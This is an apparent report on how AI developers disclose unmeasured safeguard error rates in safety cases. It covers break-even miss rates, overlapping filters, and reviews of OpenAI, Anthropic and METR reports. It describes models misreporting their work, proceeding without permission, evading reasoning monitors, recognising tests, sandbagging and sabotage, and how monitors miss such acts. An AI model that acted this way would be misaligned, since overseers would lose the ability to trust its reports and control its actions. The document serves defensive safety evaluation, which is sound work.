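| Filter blocks a harmless command | Measured | 60 of 10,000, or 0.6% (0.5% to 0.8%) | Random real commands; an engineer read the blocked ones | Agent 4.2, August 2026 |
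| Scanner misses a password | Bounded | 0 of 300, so at most 1% (rule of three) | Real leaked passwords from 300 projects, matched by a program | Scanner 2.0, July 2026 |
| Scanner flags harmless text | Borrowed | 2% (no interval given) | The vendor's test on public code; the company's code is private | Scanner 1.8, May 2025 |
| Engineers approve a harmful change | Estimated by judgement | 20% to 60% | Three senior engineers who know the review process, asked separately | Agent 4.2, September 2026 |
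| Engineers reject a harmless change | Not measured | Unknown | None | Agent 4.2, September 2026 |
| Monitor misses sabotage | Not measured | Unknown | None | Monitor 1.1, September 2026 |
| Monitor flags honest work | Measured | 12 of 4,000, or 0.3% (0.2% to 0.5%) | Random real transcripts; an engineer read the flagged ones | Monitor 1.1, September 2026 |

For the monitor's miss rate, the company would add:

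- Reason: it has no transcripts in which the agent sabotaged its work.
- Claim that depends on it: the monitor would catch deliberate sabotage before the code reaches customers.
- Test that would measure it: people who didn't build the monitor add sabotage to 300 real transcripts, and the company counts how many the monitor flags.

The company also hasn't measured how often engineers reject harmless changes, because nobody rechecks their decisions. No safety claim depends directly on this rate, but if engineers reject many harmless changes, their managers may press them to approve changes more quickly. The company could measure the rate by putting 200 changes it knows to be harmless through ordinary review.

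Without the row for missed sabotage, readers could easily mistake 0.3% for the monitor's overall error rate. The table also shows which figures would still apply if the company replaced the model behind the agent. The filter's 15% would become a borrowed rate, because a new model might write destructive commands differently. The scanner's result would probably still apply, since a leaked password looks much the same whichever model publishes it.

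### Accurate wording

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, states plainly that a rate needed for three hypotheses "was never collected" and labels all three "no verdict". It also discloses that one person made the judgements behind many of the other rates, and it publishes the raw messages so that readers can judge them again.

In many cases, a misleading sentence needs only a small correction:

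| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| No false negatives were observed. | The test included no harmful cases, so the false-negative rate is unknown. |
| The filter blocks 99% of destructive commands. | We designed the filter to block 99% of destructive commands, but we have not measured how many it blocks. |
| We found no misses in 600 conversations, so the miss rate is below 0.5%. | Only 6 of the 600 conversations involved a risk of self-harm. The system responded correctly in all 6, so its miss rate in such conversations could be as high as 39%. |

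*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found 6 that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all 6. The paper reports no false negatives and an upper bound of 0.50% on the "population-level" false-negative rate.

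That is a valid bound on the share of all conversations in which someone at risk gets no help. But the false-negative rate depends only on the 6 conversations in which someone was at risk, so its upper bound is 39%. Stamatis and colleagues do use this smaller denominator for the AI judge they tested on the same conversations. They report that it found all 6, with a 95% interval of 54% to 100% for the share it would find.

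Their larger audit found 3 conversations about self-harm in which Ash offered no crisis resources. That is 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations sampled, 0.38% of the 800 that the AI judge flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 in which clinicians confirmed a risk that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. All three rates are correct, but the largest is 250 times the smallest. A safety case probably needs the 3.75% figure, because it describes how well the chatbot works as a backup to the classifier.

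### Could disclosure help attackers?

A public list of unmeasured safeguards might show attackers where to start. Jeon had a small version of this problem while anonymising the case studies. A program checked for words that could identify the system, but its list of forbidden words revealed what Jeon was trying to hide. Jeon moved the list to a private file, then found that an earlier version was still available online.

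Disclosing a filter's exact threshold, or examples of attacks that got through, would directly help attackers. Disclosing that a safeguard's error rate was never measured would help them less, because the developer doesn't know whether the safeguard is weak either. Attackers can also test a public chatbot's filters themselves. They can't easily test an internal monitor, so it could be worth hiding even whether the monitor's error rate was measured.

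Developers can prepare two versions of the table. The public version gives each rate's status, the claims that depend on the rate and the date by which the developer plans to measure it. Trusted reviewers receive the thresholds, test cases and known misses in confidence. If even a status is too sensitive to publish, the developer should state in the public version that it has withheld a row and name the reviewers who have seen that row.

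Readers then have to trust the reviewers, so they need to know how independent those reviewers are. Srivastava's scale of independence runs from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. Reviewers also need a rule for material they aren't allowed to see. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives the whole system the lowest of four ratings if reviewers can't rate part of it because they lack access, so a developer gains nothing by withholding evidence.

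### Would it punish honest developers?

A developer who writes "not measured" may look worse than a competitor who writes nothing. The reaction to Anthropic's disclosure of auto mode's 17% miss rate is mildly encouraging. Backslash Security, a security company, acknowledged that missing one action in six sounds concerning, but praised Anthropic for publishing the figure. It argued that the classifier is almost certainly better than a person who approves 93% of requests without reading them. Anthropic later made auto mode the default on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But this is a single example, and Anthropic had measured the rate, even though the result was poor. Customers might be less forgiving of a developer who admitted to having no measurement.

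If reviewers treat a missing error rate as "not measured", a developer gains nothing by leaving it out. Reviewers must also not judge an unmeasured rate more favorably than a bad one, or developers will have a reason not to test. Neither rule helps with customers who only compare advertisements. A disclosure requirement for every developer would help more. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) calls for a similar requirement, that anyone claiming a capability for an AI system also report negative results and the populations those results came from, and argues that this would be a small burden.

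### Would it become boilerplate?

Once the table is compulsory, developers may start copying "not measured owing to limited resources" from one release to the next. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a related mistake, the "container fallacy" of assuming that a record answers a question because the record exists. In 75% of the benchmark's 64 artificial cases about decisions made by AI agents, methods that checked only whether a log was present, or whether it had the right format, overstated what the evidence could establish. Solozobov's own method looked at the contents and never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56%. Checking that a table has been completed is much easier than judging whether its contents are adequate.

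Short labels also tend to lose their qualifications. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, which rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium". The model had only "marginally" crossed the threshold for text, and its voice mode was low risk. The status "bounded" could lose its meaning in the same way if people repeat it without the number, so the two should always appear together.

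An entry for an unmeasured rate is harder to copy from one release to the next if the developer has to name the test that would measure the rate and a date for running it. Reviewers can then compare the entry with the one from the previous release. If the developer has postponed a cheap test three times, that suggests it doesn't want to know the result.

A developer should have a program compare the table with the list of rates that the safety case needs, and block the release if a row is missing, because good intentions aren't enough to keep the table accurate. While writing about checks that don't check anything, Jeon made the same kind of mistake eleven times, often in tools built to prevent it. One of those tools was supposed to run automatically whenever Jeon saved a new version of the files, but nobody had turned it on.

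That program can't check whether the entries are true. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Reviewers could pick one or two rows at random from each release and repeat the tests, which would take much less work than checking the whole table.

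## How an unmeasured rate affects the overall safety claim

When a developer marks a safeguard's error rate "not measured", every claim that depends on the rate is in doubt. The developer may still be able to defend the top-level claim by assuming the safeguard provides no protection, working out the highest error rate at which the claim would still hold, narrowing the claim, or openly accepting the doubt.

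To compare these options, suppose a chatbot handles 10 million sessions a year, and one session in a million is an attempt at serious harm. The developer can tolerate an average of one successful attempt a year. A filter screens every session, and any attempt it misses succeeds, but nobody has measured what fraction of attempts it misses.

### Giving the safeguard no credit

The most cautious option is to calculate the risk as if the filter missed everything. The developer should then expect ten successful attempts a year, so the claim fails. The filter still runs and probably stops some attempts, but the developer can't count that reduction in the argument.

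If a safety claim holds even when a safeguard is assumed to catch nothing, it doesn't depend on the safeguard's miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe two ways to build a safety case around an existing component. The developer can find reasons to believe the component has the required properties, or put it where it "needs little or no trust". They warn that the first approach may be infeasible for AI, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply such reasons.

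A safeguard can cause harm, so giving it no credit isn't quite the worst-case assumption. In Ray's experiments with a running agent, 5 attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Staff who believe a filter protects them may also check less carefully.

### Finding the break-even rate

The developer can instead calculate how bad the filter could be before the claim fails:

highest tolerable miss rate = tolerated successes / attempts = 1 / 10 = 10%

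This calculation shows how much evidence the developer needs, but it isn't evidence about the filter itself. After 29 test attacks without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is just under 10%. If the test attacks resemble real ones, the developer could probably find out in an afternoon whether the miss rate is low enough.

The acceptable miss rate depends on whether the tolerance of one success a year is an average or a limit for any given year. If the filter misses exactly 10% of attempts, the average is one success a year, but there is a 26% chance of two or more in any given year. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a miss rate of about 3.6% or less.

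The attempt rate is often unmeasured too, and it matters just as much:

| Attempts per million sessions | Attempts a year | Highest tolerable miss rate | Clean test attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | None |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Counting the attempts that the filter catches doesn't give the total, because the filter misses some. The attempt rate can also rise after release if people hear that attacks work. In a safety case, the developer should therefore report the break-even miss rate for several attempt rates, and explain which attempt rate they believe and why.

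Break-even calculations are most useful when they show that a claim can tolerate a high error rate. If the claim would hold even with a filter that missed 80% of attempts, a rough judgement by engineers might be enough. If the claim would hold only with a filter that missed at most one attempt in 100,000, no feasible test would show that the filter was good enough, and the developer would need another option.

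### Narrowing the claim

The developer could limit the chatbot to 1 million sessions a year, though this would be expensive. At the same attempt rate, there would be one attempt a year, and the claim would hold even if the filter blocked nothing.

Rewriting the safety claim without changing the release would not make up for an unmeasured error rate. For example, the claim "The filter blocks the 200 attacks on our test list" is easy to support, but it gives little reason to offer the chatbot to the public.

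It is more useful to put a probability in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contrasts a strong claim, that a system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one, that the chance of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The developer can usually be more confident in the weaker claim. Whoever approves the release also has a number to accept or reject, instead of having to guess what the developer considered acceptable when it claimed "no unacceptable risk".

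### Accepting the doubt

Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. UK regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an owner may accept a risk if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It would be hard to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate for the chatbot, since 29 test attacks might be enough.

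The owner should be a named person with the authority to stop the release, and the acceptance should have an expiry date to limit the harm if the filter doesn't work. With a useless filter, the chatbot would allow about one successful attempt every five weeks. An owner could approve a five-week release while the developer tests the filter, knowing that this might use up the whole year's tolerance. If nobody had measured the miss rate by then, the safety case would again give the filter no credit, and the release would end.

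A developer can't justify a safety claim by accepting the doubt about an unmeasured rate if that rate could easily make the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort remaining doubts by the risk they pose. A doubt is significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, and the developer then has to eliminate or mitigate it. Minor doubts fall below the threshold individually but can add up, so ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Negligible doubts stay below it even in large numbers. With an untested filter, the chatbot could allow ten successful attempts in a full year when the tolerance is one, so the doubt is significant regardless of who accepts it.

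*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* likewise argues that a developer can't accept the remaining risks while defeaters are still unmitigated.

### Layered safeguards

Suppose the developer adds a second filter, and tests show that each filter misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past both 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same attacks, it gets past both 10% of the time and the second filter adds nothing. The separate miss rates are the same in both cases, so the developer also has to disclose how much the misses overlap:

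attacks that pass both = attacks the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

For example, if each filter misses 100 of 1,000 test attacks and 40 attacks get past both, the pair misses 4%. With 100 attempts a year, the developer would expect four successes, while someone who assumed independence would expect one and conclude that the claim just held. Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between the two filters' misses, on a scale where 1 means identical misses, raises the joint rate from 1% to 2.8%.

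To measure the overlap, the developer should run every test attack through both filters separately, including the attacks that the first filter blocks. Two filters built from the same language model, or trained on the same examples, are especially likely to miss the same attacks. An attacker who can keep trying will look for attacks that get past both filters, so a fixed test set may underestimate the overlap.

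If nobody has measured the overlap, the no-credit rule still allows the developer to claim the miss rate of the better filter.

The same problem arises when a developer combines two kinds of evidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this figure by the assessor's 90% confidence that the methods are diverse enough, which gives 89.5%.

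A combined confidence of 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which seems too pessimistic if only the methods' independence is in doubt. If the methods overlapped completely, the assessor could still fall back on the 95% from testing, so the combined figure would be about 99%. The two combined figures differ only in how they treat the independence assumption, which neither method tests.

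### Assurance 2.0

Most safety cases depend on many claims besides the miss rate of a filter, and somebody has to decide how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, puts the work in this order:

1. Check that the argument is sound. Each step has to follow from the claims below it and from any "side-claim", a stated condition such as "the test attacks resemble real ones". The evidence for each lowest-level claim has to be strong enough to treat the claim as true.
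2. Search for defeaters. The developer has to refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual doubt.
3. Estimate probabilities, if they would be useful.

The aim is to justify the safety claim so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes soundness, probabilities, the search for defeaters and residual risks as four perspectives on the same question.

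Under this method, an unsupported claim leaves every claim that relies on it unsupported, including the top-level claim. Excellent evidence for nine claims doesn't make up for having none for the tenth. To restore the argument, the developer has to measure the missing rate or stop relying on it, for example by assuming that the safeguard provides no protection.

Assurance 2.0 also separates how confident someone is in a claim from how much the evidence contributed to that confidence. One measure of the contribution is the claim's probability after the evidence minus its probability before. By this measure, a test that raises confidence in a filter from 50% to 90% contributes 40 percentage points, while one that raises it from 88% to 90% contributes only 2, even though confidence ends at 90% in both cases.

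Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which software passes its tests, but the grader may be wrong. Under the probabilities they invented for illustration, the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct before any test, and passing raises that to only 99.5%. Incorrect software would pass about 33% of the time and correct software about 99%, so the likelihood ratio is only 3.

They then require the specification to be rated highly testable before testing begins, which makes a reliable grader more likely. Incorrect software now passes only 13% of the time, and the likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5. The final probability rises only from 99.5% to 99.85%, so a reader who saw only that figure would hardly notice that the test had become much more informative.

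### Applying the method to an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and four colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. They expanded a claim that the developer would take the AI offline within seven days of a new type of attack. Meeting this deadline requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five and shutting the system down within one more.

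Each of the three steps needs evidence and a side-claim, and a further side-claim states that there are no delays between them. This makes seven probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining them:

- Multiplying them, which assumes that they are independent.
- Adding up the doubts, which gives a lower limit on confidence whether or not they are independent.

Multiplying seven illustrative confidence values between 60% and 90% gives an overall confidence of 17%. The second method, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, gives zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven values would need to be about 99.3%. These values cover only one small part of a safety case, and 95% might still be too low for a catastrophic risk.

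Such high figures are especially hard to justify when one of the seven parts is an error rate that nobody has measured. Confidence in the overall claim can't exceed confidence in any part it depends on. If experts have only 50% confidence that the company would detect a new attack within a day, perfect evidence for the other six parts can't raise overall confidence above 50%.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the result falls as an argument grows and hardly depends on how the claims relate to one another. They now choose a formula according to that relationship, using a weighted average for claims that cover separate hazards and the product of the doubts for diverse evidence for the same claim. When they reworked this example, they found that multiplying the confidences was correct, because detection, revision and shutdown must all work.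 Their confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps therefore gives only about 22% overall, before any doubt about delays between them.

### What was hard to quantify

Barrett and colleagues had the most trouble with judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. They tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. For the experts, they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities matched the outcomes more closely.

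The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters were to be valid. Seven got between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model would scheme, got 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage because others can reproduce the result. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The similar scores for seven such different defeaters are also a little suspicious. These estimates belong under "estimated by judgement" in a disclosure table, with the model named.

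New kinds of attack are a harder problem. The template relies on monitoring after release to catch them, but monitoring may miss an attack that nobody has foreseen. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before anyone accepts that doubt, and nobody can assess the severity of an unknown attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, by arguing that the world could recover.

They also find that the method doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, how to assess residual risks or how much overall confidence is enough. They conclude that the probabilities are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute figures. Even so, they recommend applying methods like Assurance 2.0 as AI becomes more capable, writing standard guidelines, and having people outside the company challenge the safety case.

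Two of their smaller suggestions apply to unmeasured rates. Developers should first investigate doubts that are likely to be valid, would greatly affect the conclusion and take little effort to resolve. An easy test of an untested filter would often rank near the top. Developers should also write "a 10% chance of harm" in reports to executives rather than "a 90% chance of no harm", because people accept more risk when they read the second version.

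### Numbers or words

Safety engineers disagree about whether to give overall confidence as a number. The best argument for numbers is that words hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Two reviewers who both have "high confidence" in a filter may never discover that one means 80% and the other 99.9%. Numbers also let a developer check which assumption affects the result most and decide where more testing would be worthwhile.

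The best argument against these calculations is that they can lead people to trust a precise figure over a well-founded worry. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about how the space shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. The calculations can also hide how much the result depends on an assumption. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% give a total anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims relate to one another.

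There is also little evidence that the methods work. Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 of them and found that some could give implausible results, and that their inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these failures, but this argument is also theoretical. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Some also raised the problem of how confident to be in the confidence assessment itself.

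Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, propose a compromise. Assessors describe their confidence in ordinary words, and each word corresponds to a fuzzy set, a range of numbers with blurred edges. For example, 85% might count mostly as "high" and partly as "very high". Written rules that anyone can inspect then combine the words. Diemert and Weber demonstrate this on one automotive example, so their method is as untested as the methods it would replace.

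The critics seem right that a single figure for an unmeasured rate would mislead, because no evidence supports it. But a safety case can still give the break-even rate, beyond which the safety claim fails. "The claim fails if the filter misses more than 10% of attempts, and we don't know whether it does" is more precise than "moderate confidence", and it doesn't require an estimate of the actual rate. Overall confidence is harder to express this way, because it includes doubts about whether the argument has left something out.

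### Motivated reasoning

All of these methods rely on honest judgements from people who may want the answer to be "safe". That desire may lead to motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion someone wants influences how they weigh the evidence. A developer could choose a low attempt rate, assume that two filters fail independently and pick a convenient tolerance, without writing anything that looks false.

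Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe. The Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost in 2006, with 14 people on board, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

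Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI. He expects them to have bad "epistemic effects" on the researchers who write them, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers preparing a proper safety case do collect evidence about risks, starting early in development, when the results can still change the design. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to many AI safety cases because developers write them after building the model, to justify releasing it.

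*Assurance 2.0* addresses the bias by requiring developers to look for defeaters and record them. Barrett and colleagues go further and accept that developers will argue for their own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client. They want opponents to argue the other side, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

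The comparison with a court is only partly reassuring. A court has a judge who doesn't work for either side, whereas an AI developer often makes the final decision itself. The developer also knows far more about the system than its reviewers, so the two sides' biases are unlikely to cancel out.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by forming their own view of the weakest points and the remaining risk before they read the developer's, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends. For the chatbot, they could choose a plausible range of attempt rates and calculate the break-even miss rate themselves. If the developer's figure were much more lenient, they would know which assumption to question first.

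## What developers publish and what laws and outside reviewers ask for

AI companies publish two main kinds of safety document. A system card, also called a model card or model report, accompanies a new model and gives the model's safety test results. In a risk report, the company uses those results and other evidence to argue how dangerous the model is. An outsider can check in either document which claims depend on an error rate and whether anyone has measured that rate.

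### Scores without an explanation

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish on tests for dangerous capabilities. He concluded in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the companies usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats, where the models' scores often looked strong. He also thought the companies were underestimating their models by eliciting too little of their ability, and sharing too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

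*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* discusses OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implies that they couldn't yet do so. But o3 did well on the first of four biology tests, which OpenAI described as close to saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached its conclusion from these scores, or what scores would have changed it.

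Readers need that explanation to work out a likelihood ratio. If harmless models also tend to match the experts, perhaps because the tests mostly cover textbook knowledge, o3's scores are hardly evidence either way. Otherwise they are evidence of danger. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but nobody outside the company could check them.

The same page criticises Anthropic's claim to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The testers seemed to have elicited much less than the model's full ability on at least one test, and probably on more.

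DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme is much more explicit about how the test results are supposed to imply safety. But it covers only that model and its immediate successors, so DeepMind would have to rerun the tests to make the same claim about later models.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but acknowledges that matching the rigour of older industries is hard because of AI's "emergent complexity" as capabilities grow.

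The Indian Express points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company. A safety case that followed them would need a separate argument for releasing the model.

Several of the recommendations set goals for error rates. One is the live monitoring with high recall mentioned earlier. Until a developer specifies the recall and the test cases, the people who built almost any monitor could think it met this goal. Another is to track how often models recognise tests, and to block further work if the rate exceeds a threshold. This would make further work depend on a measurement of test validity, which few developers have tried. The threshold also has to specify the method, since Li and colleagues found that the measured rate depends heavily on how the question is worded.

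OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. If investigators later find an incident that the monitor missed, they can search these transcripts and count how many similar incidents it missed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing the guidelines might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

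In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes how it manages risk as a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move. The company's stated principle is that "if one layer fails, others help prevent harm". During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Later it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

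That principle depends on how much the layers' failures overlap, as it does for any layered safeguards. If a review finds "the combined protections" sufficient without measuring the overlap, its finding is an estimate based on judgement.

According to the post, OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including every internal setting where the model uses tools. A safety case should list the settings that are not monitored.

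OpenAI also evaluates "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This is close to recall, but it depends on the model as well as the monitor. A monitor's recall on last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's, even if the monitor is the same.

### OpenAI on the limits of its alignment tests

The company is most candid about its measurements in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. It explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so researchers rely on proxies. OpenAI uses three:

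- fixed sets of tasks that test for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as misleading users about an obstacle or exceeding permissions
- observations of the model during training and in real use
- AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

OpenAI warns that a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how they are being tested or graded) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because people usually worry that models behave well only when they know they are being tested. The models' guesses about a test's purpose seemed to explain part of the difference.

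Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Ranking is enough for choosing between two versions of a model, but not for a safety case that has to show that violations stay below a stated rate. This test overestimated the rate of misbehaviour, and another test could underestimate it.

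According to the passages of OpenAI's system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at escaping monitors that read its reasoning.

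Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but OpenAI's own study found an error in the opposite direction, so readers can't tell which way these scores are wrong. In the disclosure table's terms, OpenAI has measured how the models behave in its tests, but how much that differs from their behaviour in real use is unknown. The card does at least report changes for the worse.

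A bad test result is easier to interpret than a good one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing the tests' false-negative rate, because the tests had already detected the problem.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

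Anthropic has written risk reports about sabotage, which here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) covered the Claude models deployed in summer 2025 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

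"Very low" is an estimate by judgement, and like other verbal ratings it can hide disagreement about the actual number.

Anthropic also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could judge the evidence that the public wouldn't see. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

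In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was more critical of the reasoning this time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, but objected to the strength of the reasoning and analysis in several places. METR also thought several claims supporting the conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments.

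METR's main disagreement was about the sensitivity, or recall, of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests and investigations that look for misaligned behaviour. METR had doubts because Claude might have recognised the tests and because it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. This gave METR the impression that the assessment might have missed more. It recommended deeper investigation of test recognition and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

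The known misses show that the assessment's false-negative rate is above zero, but not how high it is. Two teams could estimate it by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose Anthropic's assessment finds 30 kinds of misbehaviour and an outside team finds 20, of which 12 are also on Anthropic's list. The assessment caught 12 of the outside team's 20, so its recall is about 60%. If it caught the same share of all kinds of misbehaviour, there would be about 50 in total.

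Biologists use this method to count animals when they can't catch them all. With only 20 cases, the recall could be from 36% to 81%. The method also assumes that the two teams find cases independently. Both teams probably find the obvious misbehaviour and miss whatever a model hides well. If so, the true recall is lower than the estimate.

METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence against frequent, visible failures but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. By the rule of three, six weeks without an incident puts the 95% upper bound on the incident rate at one every two weeks. No developer has this kind of evidence before a model's first release, so a safety case for that release can't include it.

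Anthropic responded by sending METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed that version too and published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differ. It recommends reading its review of the original, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the revision. Publishing both reviews is good because readers can see what the reviewers criticised before the developer could fix it.

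In May 2026, METR published a similar review of another Anthropic report. It covered the section on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR's agreement is less independent than it looks, because METR and the companies share some assumptions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear. Its reasons are that models probably recognise the tests for covert abilities, the testers may not elicit those abilities fully, and a model could fail on purpose. Redwood also finds that METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* depends on the assessments being reliable, although METR is less certain of this than the companies are.

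### What has changed since 2025

Stein-Perlman's complaint is less true of misalignment than it was. Anthropic's risk reports set out an argument that METR could examine step by step, and OpenAI has publicly explained why its alignment tests are only proxies.

Reports on dangerous capabilities show less sign of improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a published standard and still recommended greater transparency where reporting was limited. It came out only four months after Stein-Perlman's critique, so it can't show what developers have done since.

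Developers also still tend not to say which results would have changed their minds. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), but asked the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Without a quantitative threshold, a developer can call almost any score acceptable after seeing it.

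### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding of the main rules on evidence. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. Signatories have to run tests whose results are true of the test setting, carry over to real use and can be reproduced. They also have to:

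- allow a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers elicited too little
- test each safeguard more thoroughly the more their argument depends on it, including under attack
- explain why the risk is acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold
- provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

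A break-even miss rate, like the 10% in the chatbot example, would fit the third requirement well.

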